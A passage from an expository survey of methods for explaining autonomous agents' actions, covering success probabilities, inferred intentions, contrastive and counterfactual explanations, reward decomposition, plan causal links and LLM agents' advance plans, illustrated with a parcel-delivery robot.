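Here R is the total reward for finishing the task, and the robot limits the result to between 0 and 1. With R = 1, an action value of 0.621 gives the 89.7% above.

The third method uses the fewest resources but is the least reliable, because an action value can be low for reasons other than risk. If success is certain but ten steps away, and the robot discounts the reward by 10% per step, the action value is about 0.35 and the formula gives a 77% chance of success. The formula also assumes positive rewards. All the parcel robot's values are losses, so the formula would give a worse option a larger ratio and an equal or higher probability of success.

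Even a correct probability can be a poor explanation. If success means delivering without a breakdown, the parcel robot's options look like this:

| Option | Chance of success | Time without a breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Charging first | 99% | 14 minutes |
| Going directly | 60% | 8 minutes |
| Handing over | 100% | 20 minutes |

"Charging first gives me a 99% chance, against 60% for going directly" is a good answer for the companion. But if the companion asked about the second robot, the probabilities alone would make its turn look like a mistake, because that robot is minimising its expected time and accepts a 1% risk to save six minutes. It therefore needs to give the time, or the number of steps to the goal, along with the probability. A robot that stores its past trips can count the steps from the same record.

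Cruz and colleagues asked people to rate the explanations' usefulness from 0 to 10, and analysed answers from 183 of them. The 84 participants who knew least about machine learning rated explanations with success probabilities 7.56 on average, and explanations with raw action values 1.94. The 22 who considered themselves experts rated them 8.36 and 7.33. However, an explanation like "because it has a Q-value of 0.621" is a weak baseline. Cruz and colleagues did not test whether people would prefer a success probability to a plain statement of the circumstances, and leave that comparison to future work.

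### Inferring goals from behaviour

Sometimes nobody outside the company that built an agent can see its goals or rewards. People then guess them from what the agent does, as they do with each other. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot that stops cleaning and leaves. An observer might guess that its battery is low and it has gone to recharge. Their method turns guesses like this into hypotheses the observer can test.

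First, the observer records the agent many times, describes each situation with a few simple facts, and counts how often the agent takes each action and what happens next. The result is a policy graph, a network of situations connected by actions and their probabilities. Next, the observer proposes a desire, which the method defines as an action in a certain kind of situation. For the cleaning robot, this could be docking when the battery is low and the charging port is near. The strength of the intention in any situation s is the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire from there:

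I(s) = Σ P(path) × P(desired action | end of path)

The sum covers all paths from s to a situation where the agent could fulfil the desire. An action counts as serving the desire if it raises this probability.

Suppose the parcel robot is still learning. With its battery at 30%, it turns to the charger nine times out of ten and otherwise goes directly to the address. The observer hypothesizes that its goal is to deliver the parcel to its address without a breakdown. Before the robot chooses, the probability that it will do so is I = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951. After it turns to the charger, I = 0.99. The turn raised the probability by 0.039, so the observer can say that the robot turned to the charger to deliver the parcel.

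If an agent always takes the same action, the calculation can make that action seem to contribute nothing. For example, if the robot turned to the charger every time, the value of I would be 0.99 both before and after the turn. An action can also pass the method's second test if it *might* lead to a situation with a higher probability, but this is a weaker reason to call the action purposeful.

The observer also has to decide how probable an outcome must be before it counts as an intention, which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call the commitment threshold. With a low threshold, the observer can explain more of the agent's behaviour but attributes more intentions that the agent never fulfils. They used a threshold of 50% for Overcooked, and one agent standing at a finished pot with a dish was barely above it, with a 50.5% probability of serving the soup. The agent frequently left the serving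 to its partner, because the partner often picked up a dish too, got stuck with it and stopped cooking. In another kitchen, the agent spent 80% of its time waiting for its partner to pass it onions, and the method attributed no intention to the agent while it waited.

Agents can also have several intentions at once. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a self-driving car that brakes hard when another vehicle cuts in just as it is about to change lanes. The car intended both to change lanes and to stay safe, and it could pursue both until the other vehicle appeared. A good explanation of the braking would mention that the car then put safety first. Methods that assume a single goal, or report only the most probable ones, can't explain this change of priority.

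Montese also points out that the probability of fulfilling a desire mixes how much the agent wants something with how feasible it is. Suppose a delivery robot always goes directly to its destination and succeeds 60% of the time. It may be taking a needless risk by skipping the charger, or the way to the charger may be blocked. Montese therefore compares this figure with the potential intention, the highest probability the agent could reach by choosing the best actions for that desire. If the charger is available, the potential intention is 99%, and the robot is doing much less for the delivery than it could. If the charger is blocked and there is no other option, the potential intention is 60%, and the robot is doing all it can. Montese is still developing this work and plans to use it to map which of an agent's intentions help each other and which conflict.

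### One goal fits many actions

An explanation can name the agent's goal correctly and still not show why the agent chose this action over another. The parcel robot would have been trying to deliver the parcel whichever option it took. Dennett describes the same limit in chess. An opponent who wants to win may have dozens of legal moves, perhaps half a dozen of them reasonable. Knowing the goal rules out most moves but often leaves several.

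When someone asks a contrastive question, one of the form "why this action instead of that one?", Winikoff's procedure drops every goal that lies above both actions in the tree, since either action would have served it. If someone asks the coffee agent why it fetched its own staff card instead of a colleague's, the procedure drops the desire for kitchen coffee. The remaining explanation contains a belief (the agent had its own card) and a valuing (it preferred to use that card), but no goal.

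A goal is also uninformative when the listener supplied it. An office worker who has just told the robot to deliver a parcel learns nothing from "I want to deliver the parcel". A subgoal that the robot itself adopted, such as having enough charge, is more likely to be new to the listener. Explanations inferred from behaviour are easy to understand because the observer proposes the desires, but they can't include a goal that the observer hasn't thought of. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest using the behaviour that no proposed desire explains to come up with new ones.

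### Several goals fit one action

One problem is that an action can serve many goals. *Neuro-Symbolic Graph Transformers for Hierarchical Intention Recognition from Multimodal Human Activity Sequences*, a 2026 paper on inferring people's intentions from their actions, lists seven possible intentions behind sitting down and four behind walking away. In one recording, a person sits, looks at a phone, walks about, makes a call and types. Everything except the typing was compatible with someone coming home, but the only intention listed for typing was a computer task at work. The system classified the recording as an office work session with 99% confidence.

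The parcel robot's turn is as ambiguous as sitting down. The robot could be recharging so it can make the delivery, or returning to its charger for the night. An observer who waits will find out, but the companion is asking now. The robot can resolve the ambiguity by stating the right goal.

A goal proposed to explain a trained network's actions may be wrong. In their 2024 paper, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the goals they had proposed for their Overcooked agents, and some failed. In one kitchen, an agent never delivered soup when it had the chance, so the explanation "it wants to serve soup" was wrong there. Another agent never reached a situation where it could have fulfilled any of the proposed goals.

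A goal that passes the test can still be wrong if another goal would have produced the same behaviour. Dennett accepts that two interpretations of an agent may predict its behaviour equally well, but he thinks this hardly matters in practice for people, because their lives are so varied that few interpretations fit. It matters more for simple systems. The mechanism of a basic thermostat, for example, could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

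If a robot has only ever carried parcels along a few corridors, observers have little evidence of its goal. "It wants to deliver the parcel" and "it wants to reach the address on the label" both fit every trip it has made. To tell them apart, someone has to change the situation, for example by taking the parcel off the robot halfway. If the robot still continues to the address, anyone who relied on the first explanation will have predicted its behavior incorrectly.

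## Explaining an action by showing that the alternatives were worse

People who ask an agent "why did you do that?" often expected it to do something else. The parcel robot's companion expected it to go straight to the address. The explanation "going straight there would take 24 minutes on average, against 14.4 this way" compares the two routes, while "my battery is at 30%" and "I want the parcel to arrive" do not. The comparison can also leave out what both routes share, such as the parcel, the address and the goal of delivering it, which the companion already knew about.

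Researchers call the action someone expected instead the foil, and one action can need a different explanation for each foil. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he said he did it because that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all.

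Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants videos of three planning scenarios to find out what people ask about plans. The participants asked 168 questions, 157 of which were why-questions, and the researchers classified about 90% of all the questions as contrastive. That figure may be too high. The largest group, with 75 questions, asked why a plan included a certain action, and the researchers assumed the alternative was leaving the action out. Some of these participants may only have wanted to know what the action was for. Another 35 questions were about choosing one action over another at a particular point.

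### Changing the action or changing the circumstances

The word "counterfactual" covers two kinds of statement, which Gyevnar and colleagues illustrate with a self-driving car that stops because pedestrians are crossing the road. Saying that the car would not have stopped if nobody had been crossing identifies what triggered the stop. The other statement, that the car would have hit the pedestrians if it had not stopped, gives the reason for the action by showing the worse outcome it avoided.

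A counterfactual explanation describes what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The parcel robot could say, "if I had gone straight there, the trip would have taken 24 minutes on average". An altered-state counterfactual describes circumstances in which the agent would have chosen another action, such as "if my battery had been above 45%, I would have gone straight there". The companion learns from the travel time why the robot turned, and the office manager learns from the battery level how to stop it from turning tomorrow.

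Altered-state counterfactuals come from research on classifiers, where someone whose loan application a program has rejected may want to know which changes would get it accepted. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that defining counterfactuals as changes to the input does not carry over directly to agents that act in sequence, because their actions also depend on goals and plans. For example, the parcel robot might have gone straight to the address at 30% battery if its owner had told it that speed mattered more than reliability. A search through battery levels and positions would not find that alternative.

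### Dividing action values by type of reward

An agent with action values can compare two options by subtracting one value from the other. For the parcel robot, −14.4 − (−24) = 9.6, so charging first saves an average of 9.6 minutes over going directly. The figure doesn't show where the saving comes from. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues describe the same problem in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. In their racing game example, the action values don't show whether an agent swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle.

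Their solution is to divide the reward into meaningful types and have the agent learn a separate action value for each. If Q_c is the action value for reward type c, then

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive Δ_c is an advantage of action a₁ over action a₂, and a negative one is a disadvantage. The parcel robot has two types of loss, the time that an option takes and the expected cost of failure:

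| Charging first compared with | Time | Risk of failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going directly | −6 | +15.6 | +9.6 |
| Handing over | +6 | −0.4 | +5.6 |

The reason changes with the foil. Charging first is slower than going directly but much safer. It is faster than handing the parcel to the second robot but slightly riskier, so "because it's safer" would be the wrong answer when the handover is the foil.

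When there are many types of reward, the full list of differences gets long. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Suppose the programmer divides the parcel robot's losses more finely. Charging first takes 10 minutes of driving and 4 of charging. The 40 minutes lost to a failure consist of 15 until someone finds the robot, 15 to get it to a charger and 10 to restart it.

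| Type of loss | Charging first | Going directly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | −10 | −8 | −2 |
| Charging | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Waiting for help | −0.15 | −6 | +5.85 |
| Getting to a charger after a breakdown | −0.15 | −6 | +5.85 |
| Restarting | −0.1 | −4 | +3.9 |

The calculation has two steps:

1. **Find the advantages that are enough.** The disadvantages add up to 6. Starting with the largest advantage, the program adds advantages until their sum exceeds 6. Waiting for help contributes 5.85, which falls just short, and getting to a charger brings the sum to 11.7. Restarting isn't needed.
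2. **Find the disadvantages that make them all necessary.** Without the smaller of the chosen advantages, the sum would be 5.85. The program now collects disadvantages, again from the largest, until they exceed this figure. Charging contributes 4 and driving 2, so it needs both.

The robot could then say, "Charging first takes six more minutes of driving and charging, but I'm much less likely to have to wait for someone to get me to a charger." The explanation depends on how the programmer divides the reward into types. With only two types, a single advantage, lower risk, was enough to outweigh the extra time. If an action is better in every respect, Juozapaitis and colleagues intend both sets to be empty, but their formula would still return the largest advantage.

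### Learning values that add up

These explanations need accurate values for actions the agent doesn't take, so it has to keep trying them during training. It also has to learn the separate values consistently. In Q-learning, the agent updates its estimate on the assumption that it will choose the best action next. When the reward has several types, "best" could mean best for one type or best overall. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, updates each value as if the agent were going to serve only that type:

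Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′)

Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the action a⁺ that has the highest total value:

Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

They prove that, when the agent stores its values in a table and tries every action often enough, the separate values converge to the correct ones for its best policy. When the parcel robot is at the charger, the earlier method would calculate its value for time as if it left again immediately, but its value for risk as if it stayed and charged. Together, these values would describe a trip that is both fast and safe, which the robot can't make.

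In a similar case from a small grid game, an agent trained with the earlier method stood just below a treasure worth 15 points and kept walking into a wall until the game ended. Its separate values for gold and treasure showed why. Taking the treasure would end the game, so the value for gold was based on the agent collecting gold bars first, while the value for treasure was based on it still taking the treasure afterward. These values produced the agent's choice, but they were wrong about what it would do next.

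Separate values can also reveal problems in an agent that performs well. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft and examined its choices near the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. The smallest sufficient set of advantages contained speed and distance to the pad instead. Designers add extra rewards like these to help an agent learn, but here they almost entirely determined the agent's decisions.

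### Letting the alternative play out

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) shows what would have happened if the agent had taken the alternative action, whereas a division of rewards shows only what the agent expects. The method forces a simulated car to take the alternative action, lets it follow its usual policy for seven more steps, and displays the result next to what the car actually did. A viewer might see that changing lanes would have left the car stuck behind slower traffic.

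A single simulated run can mislead when the outcome depends on chance. The parcel robot succeeds six times out of ten when it goes directly, so one simulation would probably show it arriving six minutes earlier than if it charged first. The companion would have to see many runs to understand why the robot turned.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a system that goes back to a moment before the action and simulates many different possible futures from there. It finds the agent's reason by comparing the average rewards in futures with and without the action. It then uses the same simulations to identify the circumstances that mattered, by finding which behaviour of other vehicles best predicts the action. In one example, a car explains that it changed lanes to reach its goal sooner. When the passenger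 asks why that was faster, it answers that the other vehicle is slower and decelerating.

CEMA needs a model that can simulate the surroundings, and averaging can hide a difference between alternatives. Suppose that in futures without the turn, the parcel robot goes directly half the time and hands the parcel over the other half. Not counting breakdowns, these trips take 14 minutes on average, the same as charging first. The explanation would therefore omit time, even though charging first is six minutes slower than one alternative and six minutes faster than the other.

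### Forcing the alternative into a plan

A planning program usually has no stored value for a plan it didn't choose. Krarup and colleagues get one by having it plan again:

1. The user asks a contrastive question, such as why a robot doesn't load a certain pallet.
2. The system turns the foil into a constraint φ and adds it to the planning model Π. Any plan for the restricted model, Π × φ, is also a valid plan for the original one.
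3. The same planner solves the restricted problem.
4. The system checks the new plan against the original model and displays both plans with their costs.

In one example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets. The planner has Tom prepare the shelves and Jerry carry both pallets, which takes 20.003 minutes. A user might ask why Tom doesn't load the second pallet, since Tom passes the shelf where it sits. To force this action into the plan, the system adds a fact that becomes true only when Tom loads the pallet, and makes that fact part of the goal. The new plan takes 23.502 minutes, so the system can answer that the user's idea would take about 3.5 minutes longer.

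The method can also remove an action. After preparing the last shelf, Tom drives to another one for no obvious reason. If the system forbids this, the plan again takes 23.502 minutes, because Tom blocks the shelf where Jerry needs to unload. Sometimes the foil makes the goal unreachable. If Tom loads the pallet instead of preparing the shelf, both robots end up holding pallets with no shelf ready, and a robot holding a pallet can't prepare one.

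A planner may satisfy the constraint without testing the user's idea. When the user asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, the new plan sends Tom to do so and then completes the job as before, in 23.004 minutes. The pointless detour adds three minutes. Krarup and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version that requires the forced action to contribute to a goal. The resulting plan takes 29.003 minutes, but Tom still only puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and picks it up again. If the user had a better use for the shelf in mind, they can add further constraints to test it.

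### Finding the threshold where the decision changes

Altered-state counterfactuals require a search through circumstances instead of actions. In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà built such a search for a robot that greets people in a university entrance hall. The robot estimates each person's engagement from their distance and from whether they and the robot are looking at each other. It scores each person by multiplying this estimate by its confidence that it detected their pose correctly, then greets the person with the highest score. If no score is high enough, it gives a general greeting.

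To explain a greeting, the program tries different values for one variable at a time, recalculating everything that depends on it but leaving its causes unchanged. It looks for a threshold at which the decision changes. For instance, the robot might greet person A at any distance under three metres, but do something else at three metres or more. The robot would then explain that it greeted A because A was less than three metres away, and it could add whom it would have greeted otherwise.

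For the parcel robot, each threshold is the point where two options are equally good. When the battery is at 45%, going directly is as good as charging first. Handing the parcel to the second robot becomes as good as charging first if charging first takes 5.6 minutes longer, for example because of a queue at the charger. A manager needs the battery threshold if they want the robot to go straight to the address, or the delay threshold if they wonder why it never uses the second robot.

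Changing one variable at a time can miss a cause. Suppose the parcel robot also had to visit the charger for a software update. A full battery alone would not change its decision, and neither would cancelling the update, so the search would find no threshold for either. The search would have to change both at once to find a case where the robot decides differently.

### Valuings and the contrastive filter

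A BDI agent without costs to compare can still have valuings. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, the programmer describes each way of getting coffee by its quality, price and distance, and specifies which of these matter most. The agent can then explain that it chose the lower-quality coffee from the kitchen because that coffee was cheaper and closer, even though quality matters most to it.

Without this information, a valuing such as "I preferred charging first to going directly" only restates the choice. Winikoff's procedure would produce the same sentence for an agent that chose at random.

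To answer "why did you do X instead of F?", Winikoff starts from the full explanation and filters out what doesn't help to distinguish the two actions. Besides dropping the goals that both actions serve, the filter treats the other reasons as follows:

- **Conditions.** It removes conditions on branches that contain both actions, and the preconditions of everything the agent did before X. Winikoff reasons that someone who asks about X found nothing surprising in the earlier actions.
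- **Choices.** It keeps failed conditions and valuings from the choice where the paths to X and F separate, and from any later choices on the way to X. It removes those from earlier choices.

For the coffee agent's choice of its own staff card over a colleague's, the filter reduces six reasons to two:

| Reason in the full explanation | Kept? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| It had its own card | Yes | This made the action possible |
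| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Yes | This decided between the two cards |
| It wanted kitchen coffee | No | Either card would have served this goal |
| A staff card was available | No | This condition applies to both actions |
| The colleague with the office coffee was out | No | This ruled out a different kind of coffee |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No | It made this choice before choosing a card |

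The filter doesn't shorten the parcel robot's explanation. The robot's three options branch off at the top of the tree, so charging first and going directly share only the goal of delivering the parcel, which the full explanation already skips. The filter also keeps every option at the deciding choice, not just the foil. If all three options were open, the robot would say that it preferred its choice to using the second robot, even if nobody had asked about that option. It would also give the same reasons whichever of the two alternatives the companion asked about, unless the programmer had described the options by their time and risk.

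The filter removes more when the deciding choice is deep in a tree. To measure the reduction, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes, at most five levels and at most five children per node. These limits came from a published tree for an existing agent. For every action and each of its possible foils, Winikoff compared the lengths of the full and contrastive explanations. Once the full explanation had more than ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly the same as the full one grew. This makes sense because extra levels above the deciding choice add reasons that both actions share. The simulation only counted reasons, so it doesn't show whether the remaining reasons are the ones a person needs.

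### Foils that nobody names

When someone asks only "why did you do that?", the agent has to work out the foil. Winikoff's solution is to consider every valid foil, meaning every action that the agent didn't take but that could have come first in another branch of the same choice, and to remove a reason only if the filter would remove it for all of them.

This is cautious, but the filter may then remove nothing. When the coffee agent fetched its card, it could instead have set off for the coffee shop. With that as the foil, all six reasons are relevant again, and the answer to the shorter question includes them all. An action in the middle of a fixed sequence has no valid foil. Charging, for example, always comes after driving to the charger, so the robot would need the ordinary procedure to explain it.

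An agent can also guess a single foil. Amitai and colleagues assume by default that it is the agent's second-best action, though their method can use others. The parcel robot's second-best action is handing the parcel to the second robot, which would take 20 minutes, but its companion was thinking of going directly, which would take 24. The robot would explain that charging first is faster than handing the parcel over, and the companion would still not know why it didn't go straight to the address.

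One of Winikoff's examples has this problem. A robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation is only that it has a spatula. That would satisfy someone who expected the robot to toss the pancake, but not someone who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment, because the filter removed the fact that the first side was ready. Winikoff suspects that this mismatch is why participants in an experiment preferred the full explanation in this case, and suggests letting users name the foil.

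### When the alternative was not worse

An agent can honestly say that an alternative was worse only if it has compared the two, and many planners stop before they have found the best plan. Krarup and colleagues tested their method with 840 randomly generated questions about 12 planning problems. The typical forced alternative made the plan slightly longer, but on the harder problems many led to better plans than the original, including one that was about a third shorter. In those cases, the correct answer to "why not do it this way?" was that the planner hadn't found that plan.

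The planner also failed to solve 86 of the 840 restricted problems in the time allowed. This doesn't show that the alternatives were impossible, so a system that reported them as impossible could mislead its users.

Even a careful comparison depends on the agent's model of the world. If a faulty gauge showed 30% when the battery was full, the parcel robot's figure of 24 minutes would be wrong. Forcing the alternative into a new plan wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the planner would use the same reading.

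*Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) gives a formal account of explanations that can include corrections from a user who knows more than the agent. A counterfactual explanation can be a different sequence of actions, or a piece of knowledge that the agent lacked and that would have let it reach its goal. The account also covers agents with false beliefs. It assumes that what the user believes is true, so it works if the user can see that the battery is full, but not if the user is relying on a broken charge light.

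The agent may also not have considered the best alternative. The companion walking beside the robot might be going past the address anyway and could carry the parcel there with no effort from the robot, but the robot has no action value for asking. Users couldn't test this idea with Krarup and colleagues' method either, because they can only ask about actions already in the planner's model.

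## Explaining an action by what the agent will do next

Many actions make sense only as preparation for a later one. *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a household robot that is asked to wash a shirt and takes the dirty shirt out of the washing machine. The owner needs to know that the robot will soak the shirt in warm water before putting it back. Saying that the shirt was in the machine wouldn't explain why the robot took it out, and neither would stating the goal, which the owner already knows.

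People who work near an agent also need to know what it will do next so that they can plan around it. The parcel robot takes two minutes to reach the charger and four to charge. Suppose its delivery address is one floor up. It could say, "I'll be charged in six minutes, and then I'll take the lift and hand over the parcel." The companion then knows not to hold the lift, and a colleague who wants the charger knows when it will be free. Neither could have worked this out from the battery reading, the goal or the comparison of alternatives.

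### The next step in the goal-plan tree

The simplest way to produce such an answer is to read the next item from the agent's goal-plan tree. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues compared three rules for explaining the actions of an agent that cooks pancakes. The first cites the nearest goal above the action, the second cites the belief that made the action possible, and the third cites the next goal or action. The third rule gave the best explanations for some of the actions. Under this rule, the parcel robot would say, "I'm driving to the charger so that I can charge." The rule stops working once the robot has handed over the parcel, because no goal or action comes next.

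The rule works only if each step prepares for the next, but a tree may order steps for other reasons. Suppose the programmer has the robot drop off a letter at reception on its way to deliver a parcel. The robot would then explain, "I'm dropping off this letter so that I can hand over the parcel", even though it could hand over the parcel without dropping off the letter.

### Causal links between steps

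A planning program can check whether one step prepares for another, because it has each action's preconditions and effects. A causal link connects step A to a later step B through a fact e if A makes e true, B requires e, and no step in between makes e false. To find these links, the program takes each precondition and searches backwards through the plan for the nearest step that produces it. Driving to the charger has a causal link to charging, because it puts the robot where it needs to be. Dropping off the letter has no causal link to handing over the parcel, so the program doesn't explain the drop-off by the handover.

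However, the conditions listed earlier for the parcel robot's actions don't link charging to any later step. Charging fills the battery, but driving to the address doesn't require a full battery. The robot can set off at 30%, though it risks breaking down. A precondition either holds or doesn't, so it can't represent a risk. To link the two actions, the programmer would have to add a precondition that the battery be above 50% before the robot drives to the address.

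In *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, Lindner and Olz make the more general objection that causal links don't distinguish steps that make a later step possible from steps that make it necessary. Their example is a robot that has to serve a coke from the fridge and also make sure there is always a coke in the fridge. The fridge has room for only one, so the robot can refill it only when it is empty. Serving the coke therefore has a causal link to refilling the fridge, and the usual methods would explain that the robot serves the coke to empty the fridge so that it can refill it. If a program shortens this explanation by leaving out the middle step, the explanation becomes that the robot serves the coke so that there is coke in the fridge, which is even stranger.

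Sometimes two actions have no causal link. For example, a robot may pass too close to someone and then apologize. It could have apologized at any time, so passing too close did not satisfy any precondition of the apology, and an explanation based on causal links cannot connect the two.

Lindner and Olz's remedy is a counterfactual test, in which they ask what would happen if a fact that holds just before a step were false. If some of the later steps would then be enough to reach the goal, the fact makes the step necessary, and they call it a demander. The empty fridge is a demander because the robot could have skipped the refill if there had still been a coke in the fridge. A precondition that isn't a demander only makes the step possible, and they call it a proper enabler.

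The test gives these results for the parcel robot, if driving to the address requires a battery above half:

| Fact | Next step | If the fact were false | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery is below half | Drive to the charger | The robot could go straight to the address | Requires the step |
| The robot is at the charger | Charge | The robot couldn't charge or make the trip | Enables the step |
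| The battery is above half | Drive to the address | The robot couldn't make the trip | Enables the step |

The robot can now explain that it has to visit the charger because its battery is low, and that charging will let it make the trip to the address. An explanation based on causal links would have left out the low battery, because a low battery isn't a precondition of driving to the charger.

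The wording of a goal can change the explanation. When a robot carries a chair from an office into a hallway, the chair's presence in the office only makes the move possible if the goal is to have a chair in the hallway, but makes it necessary if the goal is to get the chair out of the office.

The test is also slower than finding causal links, and the time it takes can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. For Lindner and Olz's own robot, which asked someone to open a door, went through and asked someone to close it again, computing all the explanations took only 120 milliseconds. They leave open how to skip steps in a longer plan without producing nonsense like the coke example.

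### Shortening a plan to its subgoals

Sakai and colleagues shorten a plan by keeping the steps that are hard to avoid. Their method uses a model that the agent has learned of its surroundings:

1. Pick a state on the agent's path to the goal and simulate a few random actions from there.
2. Let the simulated agent follow its policy again, and note whether it returns to the same state on its way to the goal.
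3. Repeat this many times. The share of runs that return is the state's importance.
4. Keep a step as a subgoal if its importance is above a threshold, such as the average for the path, and the next step's importance is below it.

The building's only lift is a subgoal because the parcel robot would have to come back to it if a few random moves took the robot elsewhere. In a wide corridor, the robot would carry on from wherever it ended up, so no spot there is a subgoal. In Sakai and colleagues' test, an agent in a small maze had to fetch a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal square. The method reduced its path of about 20 steps to those three events.

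The explanation can be even shorter if the program knows what the questioner expected. The program simulates the expected actions, finds the subgoals they would miss, and mentions only the first. Suppose the companion expects a direct trip, but in the simulation the robot breaks down in the corridor. A direct trip would miss the charger, the lift and the handover, so the robot says only that it is going to charge.

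The method misses some important choices. On a motorway, if random actions take a car past its junction, the car can't easily return to it, so the junction gets a low score even though the choice there matters.

Sakai and colleagues tested whether subgoals are enough by showing 60 people the agent in three mazes. Participants knew that the agent needed a key and had to go through a door, but not where these were. For each maze, the explanation was the full path, the extracted subgoals or a random step from the path. Participants then rated how well they could predict the route, how succinct the explanation was, and how good it was overall.

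The subgoals scored higher than the random step on all three ratings and higher than the full path on succinctness. But overall ratings correlated strongly with whether people felt able to predict the route (0.74) and hardly at all with succinctness (0.08). Succinctness made a difference only when people found the route predictable, raising the average overall rating from 3.23 to 4.07 out of 5. Sakai and colleagues recommend the full path for users who want to understand the whole process and subgoals for those who want an outline. However, a random step is a weak baseline, and participants reported whether they could predict the route without having to predict it.

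In a second experiment, participants judged explanations of the agent's next action. They rated explanations that mentioned only the first missed subgoal as more succinct than those that mentioned all of them, and the other ratings didn't differ significantly. Opinions of the shorter version varied more because some people also wanted to know what would happen after the agent had the key.

### Forecasting a learned agent's rewards

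A reinforcement learning agent may have no explicit plan to shorten. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, get a forecast from its action values by dividing them by time:

Q(s, a) = E[R₀] + γE[R₁] + γ²E[R₂] + …

Here E[Rₙ] is the reward the agent expects n steps from now, and γ is the discount factor, as in Q-learning. An ordinary agent learns only the total, but this agent learns a separate value for each of the next N steps and one more for everything after that. The learning rule compares forecasts from one step to the next. For example, the reward the agent now expects three steps ahead should match the reward it will expect two steps ahead once it has taken its next action.

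In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount of 0.95, the action values are 3.26 and 3.52, which look much the same. The forecasts look very different:

- flying up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- flying down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

If the parcel robot charges first, its forecast is a loss of 1 point per minute for the first 14 minutes and 0.01 per minute for the next 40, when it might be dealing with a breakdown. If it goes directly, the forecast is a loss of 1 point per minute for the first 8 minutes and 0.4 per minute for the next 40. The total of −24 for going directly did not show how the losses were spread over time.

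Towers and colleagues retrained agents for several Atari video games to forecast their rewards over the next 40 steps, and the agents played about as well as before. In Space Invaders, the agent forecast a reward every eight or nine steps. It predicted the rewards 6 and 15 steps ahead with confidence, but was less certain about the timing of the fourth, which it spread over steps 30 to 40. In Seaquest, the forecast for firing showed a reward slightly sooner than the forecast for waiting, after which the two converged. Someone who asked why the agent fired could therefore learn that waiting would only have delayed the reward. The paper demonstrated these forecasts but didn't test whether they helped users.

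The parcel robot loses one point per minute whatever it is doing, so a reward forecast doesn't show whether it will charge or take the lift. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) presents a method that forecasts events as well as rewards. With this method, the robot could give the probability that it will be at the charger in three minutes or in the lift in ten.

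### Replaying similar situations

A video of an agent's past behavior can also show what it will probably do next. A program searches recordings of the agent for the situation most like the current one and plays what happened afterward. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared four types of explanation using the game Ms. Pacman, and these videos were the best at helping people identify an agent's goal.

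The parcel robot's companion might see a recording from last week in which the robot, with its battery at 28%, turned to the charger, took the lift and handed over a parcel. This works without anyone describing the robot's actions in words or listing its goals. But how useful the video is depends on how closely the recorded situation matches the current one. If the program compares battery levels and positions but ignores the address, it might show a delivery on the ground floor, and the companion wouldn't expect the robot to need the lift.

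### Plans that LLM agents show in advance

An LLM agent can write out its plan in ordinary language before it acts. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes how coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor do this in a "plan mode". The agent first reads the relevant files and then proposes which ones to change and how. The developer can correct the plan before the agent edits any code. The plan also serves as the agent's instructions, so a correction can change what the agent does as well as what the developer expects.

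Explaining an action by what the agent will do next only works if people read the plan. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, and six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or approving them with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the result or could undo it. Reading more carefully doesn't always help, because a plan can depend on something it doesn't mention. One plan couldn't be carried out because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki.

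Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a system that divides a plan into editable parts and shows the plan's assumptions so that developers can challenge them. In a comparison with ordinary plan modes, 16 developers made more corrections with Waypoint to what the software should do and how to check it. They reported greater control but spent longer on the review. If a language model drove the parcel robot, a plan in this format could list "the lift is working" as an assumption.

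People can also trust a flawed plan after reading it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an LLM agent for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. Three of the agent's plans had flaws. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan to produce the right result.

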